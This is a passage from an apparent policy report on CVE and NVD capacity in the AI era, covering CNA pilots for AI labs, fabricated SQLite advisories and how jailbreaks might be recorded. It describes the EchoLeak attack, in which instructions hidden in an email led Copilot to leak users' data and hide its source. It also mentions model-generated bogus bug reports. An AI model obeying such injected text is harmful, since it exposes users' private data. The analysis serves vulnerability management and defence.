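If somebody had filed each of the 8,648 successful attacks from the Gray Swan competition as a CVE record, NIST's whole team would have needed nearly eleven weeks to enrich them at its 2025 pace. The 62,000 successful attacks from the earlier contest would have taken about a year and a half.

If each combination of model and target behaviour had one record, however, there would be only about 380 records. The team could enrich them in two or three days if they were no harder to enrich than ordinary bugs.

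Flaws in AI models would probably be harder for the NVD to process than ordinary software flaws. NVD analysts work only from public information, so they would have little to analyse if a record left out the prompt. The standard fields would also fit badly. Analysts choose from a subset of the CWE weakness catalogue that reflects the most common types of software weakness, and it may have no close match for a model that follows instructions from an untrusted source. Identifying the affected product would be even harder, because one name for a hosted model can cover several releases.

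### Which AI products get priority

NIST may or may not enrich a record for an AI product, because its decision does not depend on the type of product or on whether the product includes a model.

An AI product enters the first group if attackers exploit a bug in it and CISA adds that bug to its catalogue. Few bugs meet both conditions. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions across all kinds of software in 2026 up to 27 November.

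A flaw falls into the second group if a federal agency uses the affected product. A bug in a chatbot service that an agency has licensed should qualify, while the same kind of bug in a customer-service bot for small shops may not. But NIST has not published a list of the products it covers, so suppliers and customers cannot check. The blogger at jericho.blog doubts that NIST could write such a list, since many agencies do not know everything they run. That criticism seems fair. The blogger also argued that the group must be far too narrow, because only 3,255 records were awaiting enrichment on the first day. This is less convincing, because that figure only measures the queue on one day, and NIST selected more than twice as many records over the next two months.

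The definition of critical software would probably cover much AI infrastructure. It includes software with direct access to computing or network resources, and software that depends directly on a component with such access. A framework that runs models on graphics processors could qualify, as could an agent that executes commands with an administrator's rights. A writing assistant that only edits text in a browser tab probably would not.

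A trained model is a file of numbers and has no privileges itself, although the program that runs it may have many. If a model helps with a poison recipe, that behaviour involves no elevated privilege or network access. NIST could place such a flaw in one of its groups only because of who uses the model or because attackers had exploited the flaw.

### What a scanner loses

A missing product name does the most damage. Many tools compare a list of installed software with the machine-readable CPE names in the NVD. If a record has no CPE name, the tool finds no match and gives no warning, so the administrator may assume the machine is safe. CISA stopped supplying these names in December 2024, partly because they took so long to prepare, and NIST became the only government source.

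Bos found product names from NIST for 6,755 of the 13,441 CVEs published in the first two months of the new policy, so about half had none. Some suppliers will have listed affected versions in their own records, but a tool built around NIST's names may not be able to read those records.

Without a severity score, an administrator can see the bug but not how urgent it is. Only about 20% of the new CVEs had a score from NIST, mainly because NIST no longer scores bugs that the supplier has already scored. Most users can use the supplier's score instead. Bos points out that companies selling cloud services to the US government have less choice, because the approval programme, FedRAMP, requires them to use NIST's score.

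Large companies can pay to avoid some of these gaps. Tenable released its check for the curl bug a day before the NVD added the product name, so Nessus customers did not have to wait for NIST. A rural hospital or a small town may rely on free tools and have nobody who can research a bug by hand. An article in Just Security therefore argues that selective enrichment widens the gap between organisations that can afford private data and those that can't.

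### Does every record need enriching?

The database may not need to analyze every bug, because attackers use very few of those that researchers find. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026. More than 60,000 were disclosed in that period, so about one was exploited for every 400 disclosed. Harold Booth, the NIST computer scientist who presented the April changes, said NIST wanted to focus on important bugs.

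It is hard to know in time which bugs these are. CISA adds a bug to its catalogue only after somebody has exploited it. Greig describes CVE-2026-1731, a bug in BeyondTrust's software that an AI agent had found. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week. The catalogue is also incomplete. In April it held 1,559 bugs, while the security company Flashpoint had counted more than 7,000 exploited ones.

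NIST has not always been quick to analyse bugs after CISA lists them. The inspector general checked 226 bugs that joined CISA's catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025 and that NIST had not already analysed. NIST took more than one weekday to enrich 34% of them. Its official goal is now one business day, which should be achievable because the catalogue gained only 324 bugs in eleven months, or about one a day.

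Suppliers could also do more of the work. By August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE Program were including severity scores with their submissions. Suppliers may know things about their products that NIST cannot find in public documents. NIST's officials worry that suppliers will play down their own bugs, but the officials gave the inspector general no evidence of biased scoring.

The inspector general asked three of the office's own specialists to score a random sample of bugs, with two of them working separately on each bug. They gave identical answers for only 8 of 69 bugs, or 12%. The test was strict, because the scoring standard has eight questions and both scorers had to agree on all of them. Two scorers who agreed on each question 77% of the time, independently, would match on all eight only about 12% of the time (0.77⁸). NIST adds that its analysts get several months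 of training and that a colleague checks every score. The result suggests that a score depends a good deal on who gives it. This makes a second score from NIST less authoritative than users may think, so they may lose less if each supplier scores its own bugs. But it also makes scores from hundreds of different suppliers harder to compare.

Product names are harder to delegate. Even large companies have struggled to write them in NIST's format, and analysts then have to redo the entries. Suppliers have had to send changes to the naming dictionary by email, and analysts process each one by hand. NIST is building a console that would let outsiders submit entries directly. The console could save more time than dropping the severity scores, because analysts spend most of their enrichment time on product names.

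### Using AI for enrichment

NIST hopes that AI can do part of the work. In NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*, Booth and Jon Boyens, who runs the agency's computer security division, describe a tool called V-etalon that uses AI to help enrich records. When they wrote in August 2026, they still planned to publish it on GitHub.

NIST also held a webinar on 17 September about using AI agents for enrichment. In its notice, *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), NIST promised "early results with the use of the tool at the NVD" but gave no figures for speed or accuracy. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether the tool could triple the team's output, which is about what August's arrivals would have required.

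The inspector general's office tried an AI model on the same severity-scoring test and found about as much inconsistency as among its own specialists. This result is discouraging, but the evidence is limited. The evaluation does not name the model, and today's models may well do better. Consistency is also easier for a machine to achieve than correctness, since a tool could give the same wrong score every time.

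Filling in product names may be a better use of AI. A model can read a supplier's advisory, find the affected versions and draft an entry in the right format, and an analyst can check the draft against the advisory. The model would do the most time-consuming part of the job, and a person would remain responsible for the result. But each name has to match the dictionary exactly, and a wrong one could cause every scanner that relies on it to miss the bug.

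### The August 2026 request for information

On 12 August NIST published a notice asking the public 30 questions about how to modernise the NVD. Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reported that NIST considers periodic scanning and manual repair increasingly inadequate and wants a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated". NIST also asked which tasks AI could take over and which humans should still review, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. Comments closed on 13 October.

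Outside experts disagree on how far automation should go. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that AI is good at finding obscure bugs in source code, but that he would not yet trust it to repair critical systems. His caution is about fixing bugs rather than describing them. Somebody who notices a bad NVD entry can correct it, but a bad automatic repair can shut down a factory.

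Others want to change the organisations as well as the tools. In June 2026, ITIF, a technology policy think tank, published *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks*, which called for better coordination between agencies, newer infrastructure and an effort to win back the trust of security professionals. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, answered NIST's request jointly with the Software Safety Institute. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and propose four structural changes to rebuild the CVE ecosystem.

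### Where model-behaviour flaws fit

None of these plans is mainly about flaws in how AI models behave. When Booth and Boyens discuss AI, they mean systems that find bugs, exploit them or help to process the records. Enriching software vulnerabilities found by AI faster would free up analysts, but it would not settle how to name a model or score a jailbreak.

ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reported that one part of NIST's request asked whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an environment shaped by AI. A respondent could have answered that these tools do not work for a model that refuses a request nine times and grants it the tenth. However, NIST's own description of the CVE Program still refers to vulnerabilities in "specific code bases, such as software applications or open libraries".

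NIST could not add flaws in AI models to the NVD on its own. The database copies its entries from the CVE List, so a jailbreak could appear in the NVD only after a CNA had decided to give it an identifier.

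## More organisations that issue CVE identifiers, including OpenAI and Anthropic

The CVE Program delegates the numbering of bugs to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) because it does not employ enough people to number every bug itself. Most CNAs are software makers that cover their own products and pay their own staff. When more bugs are reported, the CVE Program can recruit more CNAs or rely on existing ones to publish more, whereas NIST needs more public money for analysts.

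The programme had 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), and more than 530 by August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Organisations called Roots recruit, train and supervise groups of CNAs, such as those in one country or industry. MITRE and CISA oversee the Roots.

Someone who finds a bug first looks for the supplier on the programme's list of partners. If the supplier is a CNA, it decides whether to assign a CVE number. If not, another CNA may cover the product, as GitHub does for many of the open-source projects it hosts. If no other CNA covers it, the case goes to a CNA of last resort. MITRE takes most of these cases, and CISA takes those in industrial control systems and medical devices.

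New CNAs account for little of the recent growth in capacity. The number of CNAs grew by about 6% between March and August. In *SoK*, a review of AI's role in finding and fixing software flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 4,302 new CVE records in January and 16,949 in October, nearly four times as many. (Google's researchers counted 5,045 for January, so the two counts evidently use different methods.) Six issuers produced two thirds of the increase over 2025: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. GitHub had published more than 7,000 identifiers by early August. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub believed this was an annual record for a CNA and called it "an alarming metric".

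As with severity scores, a supplier that issues CVE identifiers for flaws in its own products has a reason to play those flaws down. When the surveillance company Flock became the CNA for its cameras and licence plate readers in October, Kapko (2026) raised this concern in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*.

Delegation helps least with software that nobody maintains. Daniel Larson of CISA said at a forum in July that AI tools were finding bugs in abandoned projects and in components with no obvious owner, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026). CNAs of last resort then have to make decisions with incomplete technical information. If a supplier exists, they depend on its expertise, but it may be too busy to answer in time. A working group of researchers is testing a "dibs" system to assign CVE identifiers more quickly to bugs that are already public, according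 to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*.

### The funding scare of 2025

CISA is the CVE programme's only sponsor, and its contract with MITRE nearly expired in April 2025. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that members of the board, which directs the programme, received a memo about a possible break in MITRE's work the week the contract was due to end. CISA extended it at the last minute.

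Lindsey Cerkovnik, then head of vulnerability response at CISA, said in April 2026 that contracts and funding were secure and that "Funding has never been an issue". The trouble in 2025 may therefore have been renewing the contract rather than finding the money. But Cerkovnik declined to give specifics, so outsiders cannot tell how long the present arrangement will last. Starks reported that budget cuts at CISA have led some experts to ask whether another organisation should take over. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Cerkovnik was due to start a new job in November.

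### The pilot for AI companies

OpenAI was already a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for flaws in its own products, under a policy it published in November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). In the summer of 2026, under a pilot, the CVE Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic a second, temporary role assigning CVE identifiers to bugs that their models find in other people's software. The pilot does not cover jailbreaks of ChatGPT or Claude.

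The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* contains the rules for the pilot, which runs for six months and ends with a formal review. The programme may then extend, change or drop it. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, dates Anthropic's designation to 28 July 2026. If the six months began then, the pilot ends in late January 2027.

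A company in the pilot must have reproducible evidence of a bug, and a human must confirm the finding. The CVE record must give the weakness type, point to a repository or download for the product, and describe the affected versions as usefully as possible. If the attack works only on an unsupported or unrealistic installation, the company should not assign a CVE identifier.

Next, the company has to establish whether another CNA is responsible for the bug. It must not assign a CVE identifier if the supplier is a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible. It must also check whether anybody has already reported the same bug, and take unclear or disputed cases to the Root. It should propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainers have said they don't want one.

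If the supplier is not a CNA, the company must tell the supplier that it can get a number from any CNA. The company can assign a number and publish the record itself if no other CNA has done so after 72 hours.

Three days is very short compared with the 90 days researchers commonly give a supplier to release a fix before they publish the details, or the 27 days curl took from reserving its CVE number to publishing its advisory. The pilot also requires participants to notify suppliers before disclosure and to avoid exposing unpatched bugs unnecessarily. The 72-hour rule was probably meant to settle who assigns the number, so that a silent supplier cannot block it. But it also allows publication, so a volunteer who checks project email once a week could find the record already public. The pilot does not specify how a company should weigh the 72-hour rule against the requirements to notify suppliers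 and limit exposure.

### What is known about results

The CVE Program is tracking feedback on the pilot in public GitHub issues. On 19 August the Board discussed how outsiders saw the pilot and asked a small group to look at scope, duplicates and credit. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for that day do not include a count of identifiers assigned or an error rate.

Some indirect evidence comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and selected partners have used restricted models to look for bugs since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. By early November, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings, marked 1,654 of them as duplicates and 217 as fixed, and withdrawn another 419. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and is itself a large CNA,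 so it competes with Anthropic to some extent.

The 217 fixes make Anthropic's record look worse than it probably is, because maintainers can only fix bugs they have heard about. Lbath and colleagues counted 5,087 reports from Anthropic to outside maintainers, 629 of which (about 12%) had led to fixes. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the reports that an outside firm reviewed first and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. This seems to support the pilot's requirement for human validation, but the two groups of reports may also differ in age and severity.

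Anthropic, meanwhile, sends model-written bug reports that no human has reviewed to open-source projects that agree to receive them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from this service did not describe vulnerabilities, though some of the 19 may still be ordinary bugs worth fixing. Under the pilot, somebody at Anthropic would have had to separate the vulnerabilities from the other reports before assigning any CVE identifiers.

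### Would these rules work for flaws in model behaviour?

Suppose the CVE Program extended the pilot to model-behaviour flaws, and Anthropic's staff found a jailbreak that worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. All three companies are CNAs, so Anthropic could not assign a CVE identifier to the flaw in any of their chatbots. Each company would decide for itself whether the jailbreak counted as a vulnerability.

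The 72-hour rule would apply if the jailbreak worked on a model from a small company that is not a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). Anthropic could then publish a record for that model after three days, while the same prompt still worked on the larger companies' chatbots. Participants in the pilot are instructed to notify the supplier of the vulnerable product. That is enough when one supplier owns the faulty code, but an attack that transfers affects models from many suppliers, and the finder may have tested only a few of them.

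A similar problem has begun to appear with ordinary software. In October three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date, as Lbath and colleagues describe. The Linux kernel's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with an AI model as already public, presumably because others with the same tools will find it too. The parties who reported the PHP flaw could confirm that it was the same one by comparing the code, but two people who find different jailbreaks have no shared code to compare. The simulation template in the Gray Swan contest could count as 63 flaws or as one, and the pilot's duplicate check would not help a CNA decide which.

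An open-weight model such as Qwen could meet the requirement to name a repository or download, because it has a download page and a tester can state exactly which file they used. Claude and ChatGPT run on their makers' servers and can't be downloaded, so the nearest equivalent would be a dated model name.

Other rules would need only small changes. "Reproducible evidence" could mean a success rate, such as a prompt working in 7 of 50 attempts on a dated version of the model with stated settings. Human validation might be even more useful than it is for software, given how often the automatic judges in the MLCommons benchmark disagreed with people, but it would be slow because someone has to read the model's answers.

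Outsiders cannot write a patch for a closed model, but the pilot also encourages companies to suggest controls that customers can add themselves. This suits AI agents well, because approval steps and similar limits work without changing the model.

### The forum of July 2026

More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's online forum on 30 July about bugs found with AI. The organisers ran live polls and asked participants to describe changes they had seen themselves. Almost half worked on receiving and checking reports, and 44% on assigning or publishing CVEs (they could choose more than one role).

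Several participants said the number of reports they received had grown tenfold or more. They complained of duplicates, false alarms and long, polished reports of bugs that did not exist. Many mentioned burnout. Checking reports had become the main bottleneck, and some teams had set up separate queues for reports from AI. Others found that AI saved them time, for example in writing CVE descriptions or reproducing bugs, but usually not enough to make up for the extra reports. Researchers were generally more positive about automation than the open-source maintainers who receive their reports.

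The survey is better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common they are. People struggling with AI-generated reports were more likely to attend, and the organisers treated the poll as a trial run. The notes do not include the number of people who reported a tenfold rise, and a smaller group had noticed no meaningful change.

Still, a tenfold rise in reports to some inboxes is compatible with a much smaller rise in published records. CNAs published 89,749 CVE records between January and October 2026, about 2.3 times the 39,638 published in the same months of 2025. Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security said at the forum that people must review and coordinate a finding before it becomes a CVE. Duplicates and false reports take up their time but should never reach the public list, and unprocessed reports don't appear there either, so the list understates the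 work.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, Ficorilli said that the first four months of 2026 were full of "AI slop", but that most reports since then had been valid. The remaining bad reports have become harder to spot, and Ficorilli said they can be so convincing that maintainers may find it easier to make the suggested change than to work out whether the bug is real.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

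Lbath and colleagues searched the public CVE List for records that name an AI system or its operator as the finder, and added bugs from lists published by AI labs and other companies. They found 268 such records for 2025 and 2,290 for the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 records were only 2.6% of all records for that period.

This count is a lower bound because credits are optional, and only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder. Researchers who used an AI model may also take the credit without mentioning the model, and suppliers who scan their own code have little reason to credit anyone. The count could wrongly include a few bugs that an AI company's staff found by other means, but these are unlikely to matter much.

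Between 2019 and 2025, the number of records that suppliers issue for their own software never grew by more than 30% a year. If the number of all records had grown by 30% in 2026 without AI, CNAs would have published about 51,500 by the end of October, roughly 38,000 fewer than they did. That difference is the most that AI could plausibly have added.

| Assumption | AI-found records, January to October 2026 | Share of all records | Share of the rise since 2025 |
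|---|---|---|---|
| Only records that name an AI finder | 2,290 | 2.6% | 4% to 5% |
| Records without credits have the same AI share as those with credits | about 5,300 | 6% | about 10% |
| AI found everything above 30% growth | about 38,000 | 43% | about 76% |

The true share is probably well above the second row. Records that suppliers issue for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose only 1.6 times. Suppliers always had access to their own code, so a new way of searching it would explain the sudden jump, and nobody would credit a tool for finding these bugs. The timing also fits. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that organisations Epoch AI considers notable disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model came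 out in April.

However, the share of records that name an AI finder stayed between 2.4% and 2.8% in every quarter of 2026, while the total number of records rose steeply. If AI caused the rise and people credited it as often as before, that share should have grown. Perhaps suppliers' uncredited AI searches grew fastest, or people stopped mentioning AI as it became an ordinary tool. Other causes may also have contributed more than the timing suggests, such as CNAs publishing bugs that they would once have fixed without a record. Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI's share of the rise is still unknown, and they recommend that records name the tool that found each bug. Making this a required field would help to determine AI's share.

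### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

In July 2026 somebody set up a GitHub page with dozens of security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a small database engine built into a great many other programs. Some of the supposed bugs soon had CVE identifiers and severity scores as high as 9.8 out of 10. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, initially gave one of them the maximum score.

Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, describes how the security company JFrog checked the 55 SQLite advisories. Its researchers downloaded the versions of SQLite that the advisories named and looked for the faulty code. One advisory placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers did not add until two years after the named version. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with only 2,706 lines. The researchers also ran the sample attacks, and none caused a crash. They concluded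 that 54 advisories were invented, probably by an AI model, and that one described a real bug.

JFrog also ran the text through an AI-writing detector, but this is much weaker evidence because such detectors make mistakes. The missing code is decisive whether a person or an AI wrote the advisories.

The author did not need to fool a software supplier, because anyone can submit a bug through MITRE's public form without proving their identity, and no later step requires a working demonstration. A CNA run by SQLite's own developers would presumably have noticed that the functions did not exist. The episode therefore supports delegation more than it undermines it, though it also shows how little the CNAs of last resort can check when thousands of reports arrive.

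MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch of false records on the day JFrog published its analysis, according to Coopersmith (2026) in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*. The records had been public for only a few days, but in that time a company that patches by severity score could have sent staff to look for a critical bug that did not exist.

An invented jailbreak would be much harder to expose. JFrog was able to show that a file was too short to contain the lines in question. But if somebody claims that a prompt works on a chatbot 2% of the time, even a long run of failures would not fully disprove it, and the claimant could always say that the provider had since changed the model.

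### Pressure to combine flaws, and CISA's quality plan

Real bugs can also get poor records. On 5 August the CVE Board discussed a CNA that had put several vulnerabilities into one record because the volume was growing and combining them saved time, according to the CNA. The CVE Program objects because scanners and other tools rely on each bug having its own CVE number. If a company fixes two of five bugs that share a number, its tools may list all five as fixed or none.

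In September the Board decided to tighten the rule that each identifier should cover one vulnerability. The CVE Program's minutes for 2 September describe a plan to change "should" to "must" wherever this rule appears in the CNA rules. CNAs that refuse to comply could face retraining and eventually removal. The change is sensible for software, where people can usually tell two bugs apart, but it would not settle how to count rephrased jailbreaks, and a CNA that guessed wrong could then face penalties.

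CISA's plan for better CVE data, published on 22 September, is broader and divides quality into four areas: how the programme is governed, who takes part, the data systems, and what the records contain. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, lists some of the suggested measures, including the share of records that meet set criteria and how often CNAs have to correct a record after publication. The second measure would have picked up the invented SQLite bugs, but only after they had caused harm. CISA set no targets or deadlines.

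Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that CISA could already calculate many of these measures but does not share the results. Without current figures, nobody will be able to tell in a year whether the records have improved. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype supported the plan's aims but wanted to see better data before believing that a new era had begun.

### Can the programme keep up?

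At the Black Hat security conference in August, Cerkovnik said that the CVE Program "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, who sits on the CVE Board and leads the Intel team that responds to flaws in the company's products, disagreed the next day at the DEF CON conference. "I don't think it is capable of keeping up at this point," Noble said, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Jerry Gamblin, whose forecast for 2026 turned out far too low, argued at the July forum that the growth in CVEs is not a catastrophe. The programme exists to give bugs names, and the list is growing partly because more organisations are finding and documenting bugs that used to go unrecorded. Only a small fraction of these bugs need urgent action. Gamblin also thinks that words like "apocalypse" lead managers and suppliers to respond badly, and would rather measure exploitation and repairs than count CVEs.

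If keeping up means issuing CVE identifiers, the evidence since August favours Cerkovnik. CNAs published almost 17,000 records in October, four times as many as in January. Findings by Lbath and colleagues also partly support Gamblin. They sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys bugs from researchers and reports them to suppliers. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. It was 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that is based on only 28 cases. Attackers have also not become noticeably faster at exploiting newly published bugs.

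Noble's doubt looks stronger for the work around CVE numbers, such as fixing flaws and keeping records accurate. Maintainers outside the big companies have fixed the flaws in only 5% to 26% of the reports sent to them in bulk. That problem is older than AI, but it matters more as reports increase. The fabricated SQLite records and the bundled ones suggest that some CNAs already sacrifice accuracy to save time. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, another Board member, warned that the programme must "rise to the moment" or a competing system could replace it.

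Delegating work to AI companies could also add capacity for handling flaws in model behaviour, since OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can already issue CVE identifiers and employ people who understand their own models. Gamblin's reassurance would be harder to apply to these flaws, because it depends on knowing which few flaws attackers are using, and CISA's catalogue of exploited bugs includes only those with a CVE identifier.

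## The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw and which AI flaws receive a CVE identifier

Some flaws that depend on how a model behaves already have CVE identifiers. One of the best known is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs.

### What EchoLeak allowed and how Microsoft fixed it

The attacker only had to send an email that looked harmless but contained instructions for Copilot, which scanned users' mail in the background. Copilot could then follow the instructions, extract sensitive information from the user's files and messages, and hide where the instructions had come from. The user did not have to click on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) described this as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent.

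Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found the flaw and told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered related problems in May, and finished the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim published its findings on 11 June. The process took about five months, while curl released a repaired version 29 days after the first report of its token leak. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that the process was very slow, partly because the flaw was so new that Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain it to them. Microsoft said that the flaw had not affected any customers and that customers did not need to act.

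Coordinated disclosure worked for Microsoft's product much as it does for ordinary software. But Gruss believed similar attacks might work on other companies' agents, such as those built on Salesforce's Agentforce. Aim hoped publication would make those companies "wake up", which suggests that most had no earlier warning.

EchoLeak was partly a flaw in a product and partly a flaw in how models behave. Gruss blamed the way agents handle trusted instructions and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points and failed. It then changed the product, but the underlying model probably still had some tendency to follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read. Gruss thought a lasting fix would need either models that separate instructions from data more reliably or mandatory limits in the applications around them.

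### What a customer learns from the record

A customer who looks up the CVE identifier finds very little information. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) describes the flaw in one sentence as "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" that an unauthorised attacker could use to disclose information over a network. The severity fields show that the attacker needed no account and no help from the user. CISA added that it knew of no exploitation and that attackers could automate the attack.

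Microsoft entered a hyphen in the record's field for the affected version and added the tag for products that exist only as online services. Customers therefore can't find out when the flaw first appeared, when Microsoft fixed it or which model Copilot was using. A company that wanted to search its old email for attacks would not know how far back to go.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and the NVD scored it 7.5. They agreed about how easy the attack was, but only Microsoft judged that an attacker could alter some data and that the harm spread from the vulnerable component to something under separate control, which CVSS calls a change of scope. The disagreement about scope accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 points. Scope is hard to judge for an assistant that reads a user's files on the user's behalf, because one could count the assistant and the files as one system or two.

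The weakness type has also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it as CWE-77, command injection. Microsoft's current record lists it as CWE-74, a broader category that covers injection of any kind. Neither category is specific to AI.

Four months later Microsoft published another record with the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Its description in GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) is also almost the same, though the product is Copilot in Word. The records show that Microsoft counted two vulnerabilities, but not whether the second was a new technique or a variation on the first. Intruder lists another Copilot record that is just as brief.

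Even so, a CVE record with few details is better than no record, because suppliers can repair an online service without telling anybody. Microsoft began only in June 2024 to publish CVEs for cloud flaws that need no customer action. Google followed that year, according to CVE Board notes (2024).

### Prompt injections with versions and dates

GitLab, which makes a code-hosting platform, published a much more useful record for CVE-2024-3303 in February 2025. This flaw was also a prompt injection that exposed private data, in this case the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). The record, reproduced in CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists all versions from 16.0 up to the fixed releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as affected, and in it GitLab tells customers to upgrade to one of those releases. A scanner could check for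 this flaw the same way it checks for the curl bug.

Who runs the software explains the difference between the records better than AI does. Many customers run GitLab on their own servers, while Microsoft runs Copilot itself. But a record for an online service can also be precise, and Microsoft could have stated when EchoLeak affected Copilot. Amazon did this in November 2026 in CVE-2026-136267, which covers a flaw in its hosted coding assistant, Kiro Web, and gives the affected period as 18 May to 30 October 2026.

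| Record | Who runs the product | Affected versions | Model named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | None given | No |
| CVE-2024-3303, GitLab | Often the customer | 16.0 up to three repaired releases | No |
| CVE-2025-36730, Windsurf coding tool | The user | 1.10.7 | SWE-1 |
| CVE-2026-136267, Kiro Web | Amazon | By date | Five examples |

GitLab filed its flaw under CWE-1427, a weakness type added to the catalogue in 2024. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. According to CWE data, only 32 CVE records used it by early December 2026.

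That number is a poor count of prompt injections. It leaves out EchoLeak, because Microsoft chose a different type, and the 32 include a flaw in IBM's operating system IBM i that involves an unsafe call to a software library and no language model, so IBM probably chose the wrong type. According to the catalogue's guidance, jailbreaks and hidden instructions from third-party sources may also have a different root cause and need a different type. It is therefore unclear whether the type would fit even EchoLeak, and it would be little help to a CNA that wanted to assign a CVE identifier to a jailbreak.

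### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes AI models and software for running them, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVEs should almost always go to the software around a model. Its security team compares a model to a database. If a website passes a visitor's text straight to its database, the visitor can slip in commands and read private records. The database is working as designed, and the fault is in the website for not cleaning the text. NVIDIA says that a model responding to a malicious prompt is also working as designed, and that the application should have controlled access or caught the prompt.

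The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can reliably stop attacks on a database by sending commands and data separately, but nobody has an equally reliable method for language models, which receive both as text. An application's maker can limit what the model can do, but can't guarantee that cleaning emails will remove every instruction.

CVE-2019-20634, an early CVE record for a machine-learning flaw, mostly supports NVIDIA's position. It concerns Proofpoint's email filter, which put its spam scores in the headers of the messages it processed. Researchers collected the scores, trained a copy of the filter's model on them and studied the copy to learn how to write emails that the real filter would let through. The record names the Proofpoint product, in versions up to 8 September 2019, although people sometimes cite it as a CVE for a model. Proofpoint could make copying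 much harder by hiding the scores, and NVIDIA likewise blames the theft of models on applications that allow unlimited queries or reveal too much in their answers. However, hiding the scores would not change which words improved an email's score, so anyone who already had a copy could still use what they had learned.

### Jailbreaks, leaked training data and poisoned models

NVIDIA proposes two tests for giving a model its own CVE. First, the model must have failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. Second, the problem must be specific enough to that model for an identifier to help users find and fix it. NVIDIA says almost nothing passes either test.

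The first test depends heavily on what "intended" means. NVIDIA often seems to mean only that the model applied the numbers it learned in training. But a model that an attacker has poisoned does that too, so on this reading nothing could pass the test, including the one case that NVIDIA treats as an exception. The test makes more sense if "intended" refers to what the developer was trying to build.

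A chatbot that explains how to make a poison when the user asks for a scene in a play has failed to do what its developer intended. But it has not clearly violated a security property, because nobody's data has leaked or changed and the service is still running. NVIDIA is probably right that most jailbreaks of this kind fail the first test. But a hidden instruction that makes an agent send out private files plainly breaks confidentiality.

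NVIDIA's use of the second test is weaker. NVIDIA says that any model with unrestricted access is vulnerable to such attacks, so a CVE would only repeat a fact about all models. This is true of jailbreaks as a class, but individual jailbreaks differ greatly in which models they work on. Fang and colleagues found one that worked every time on one model and never on another, which would matter to somebody choosing between the two.

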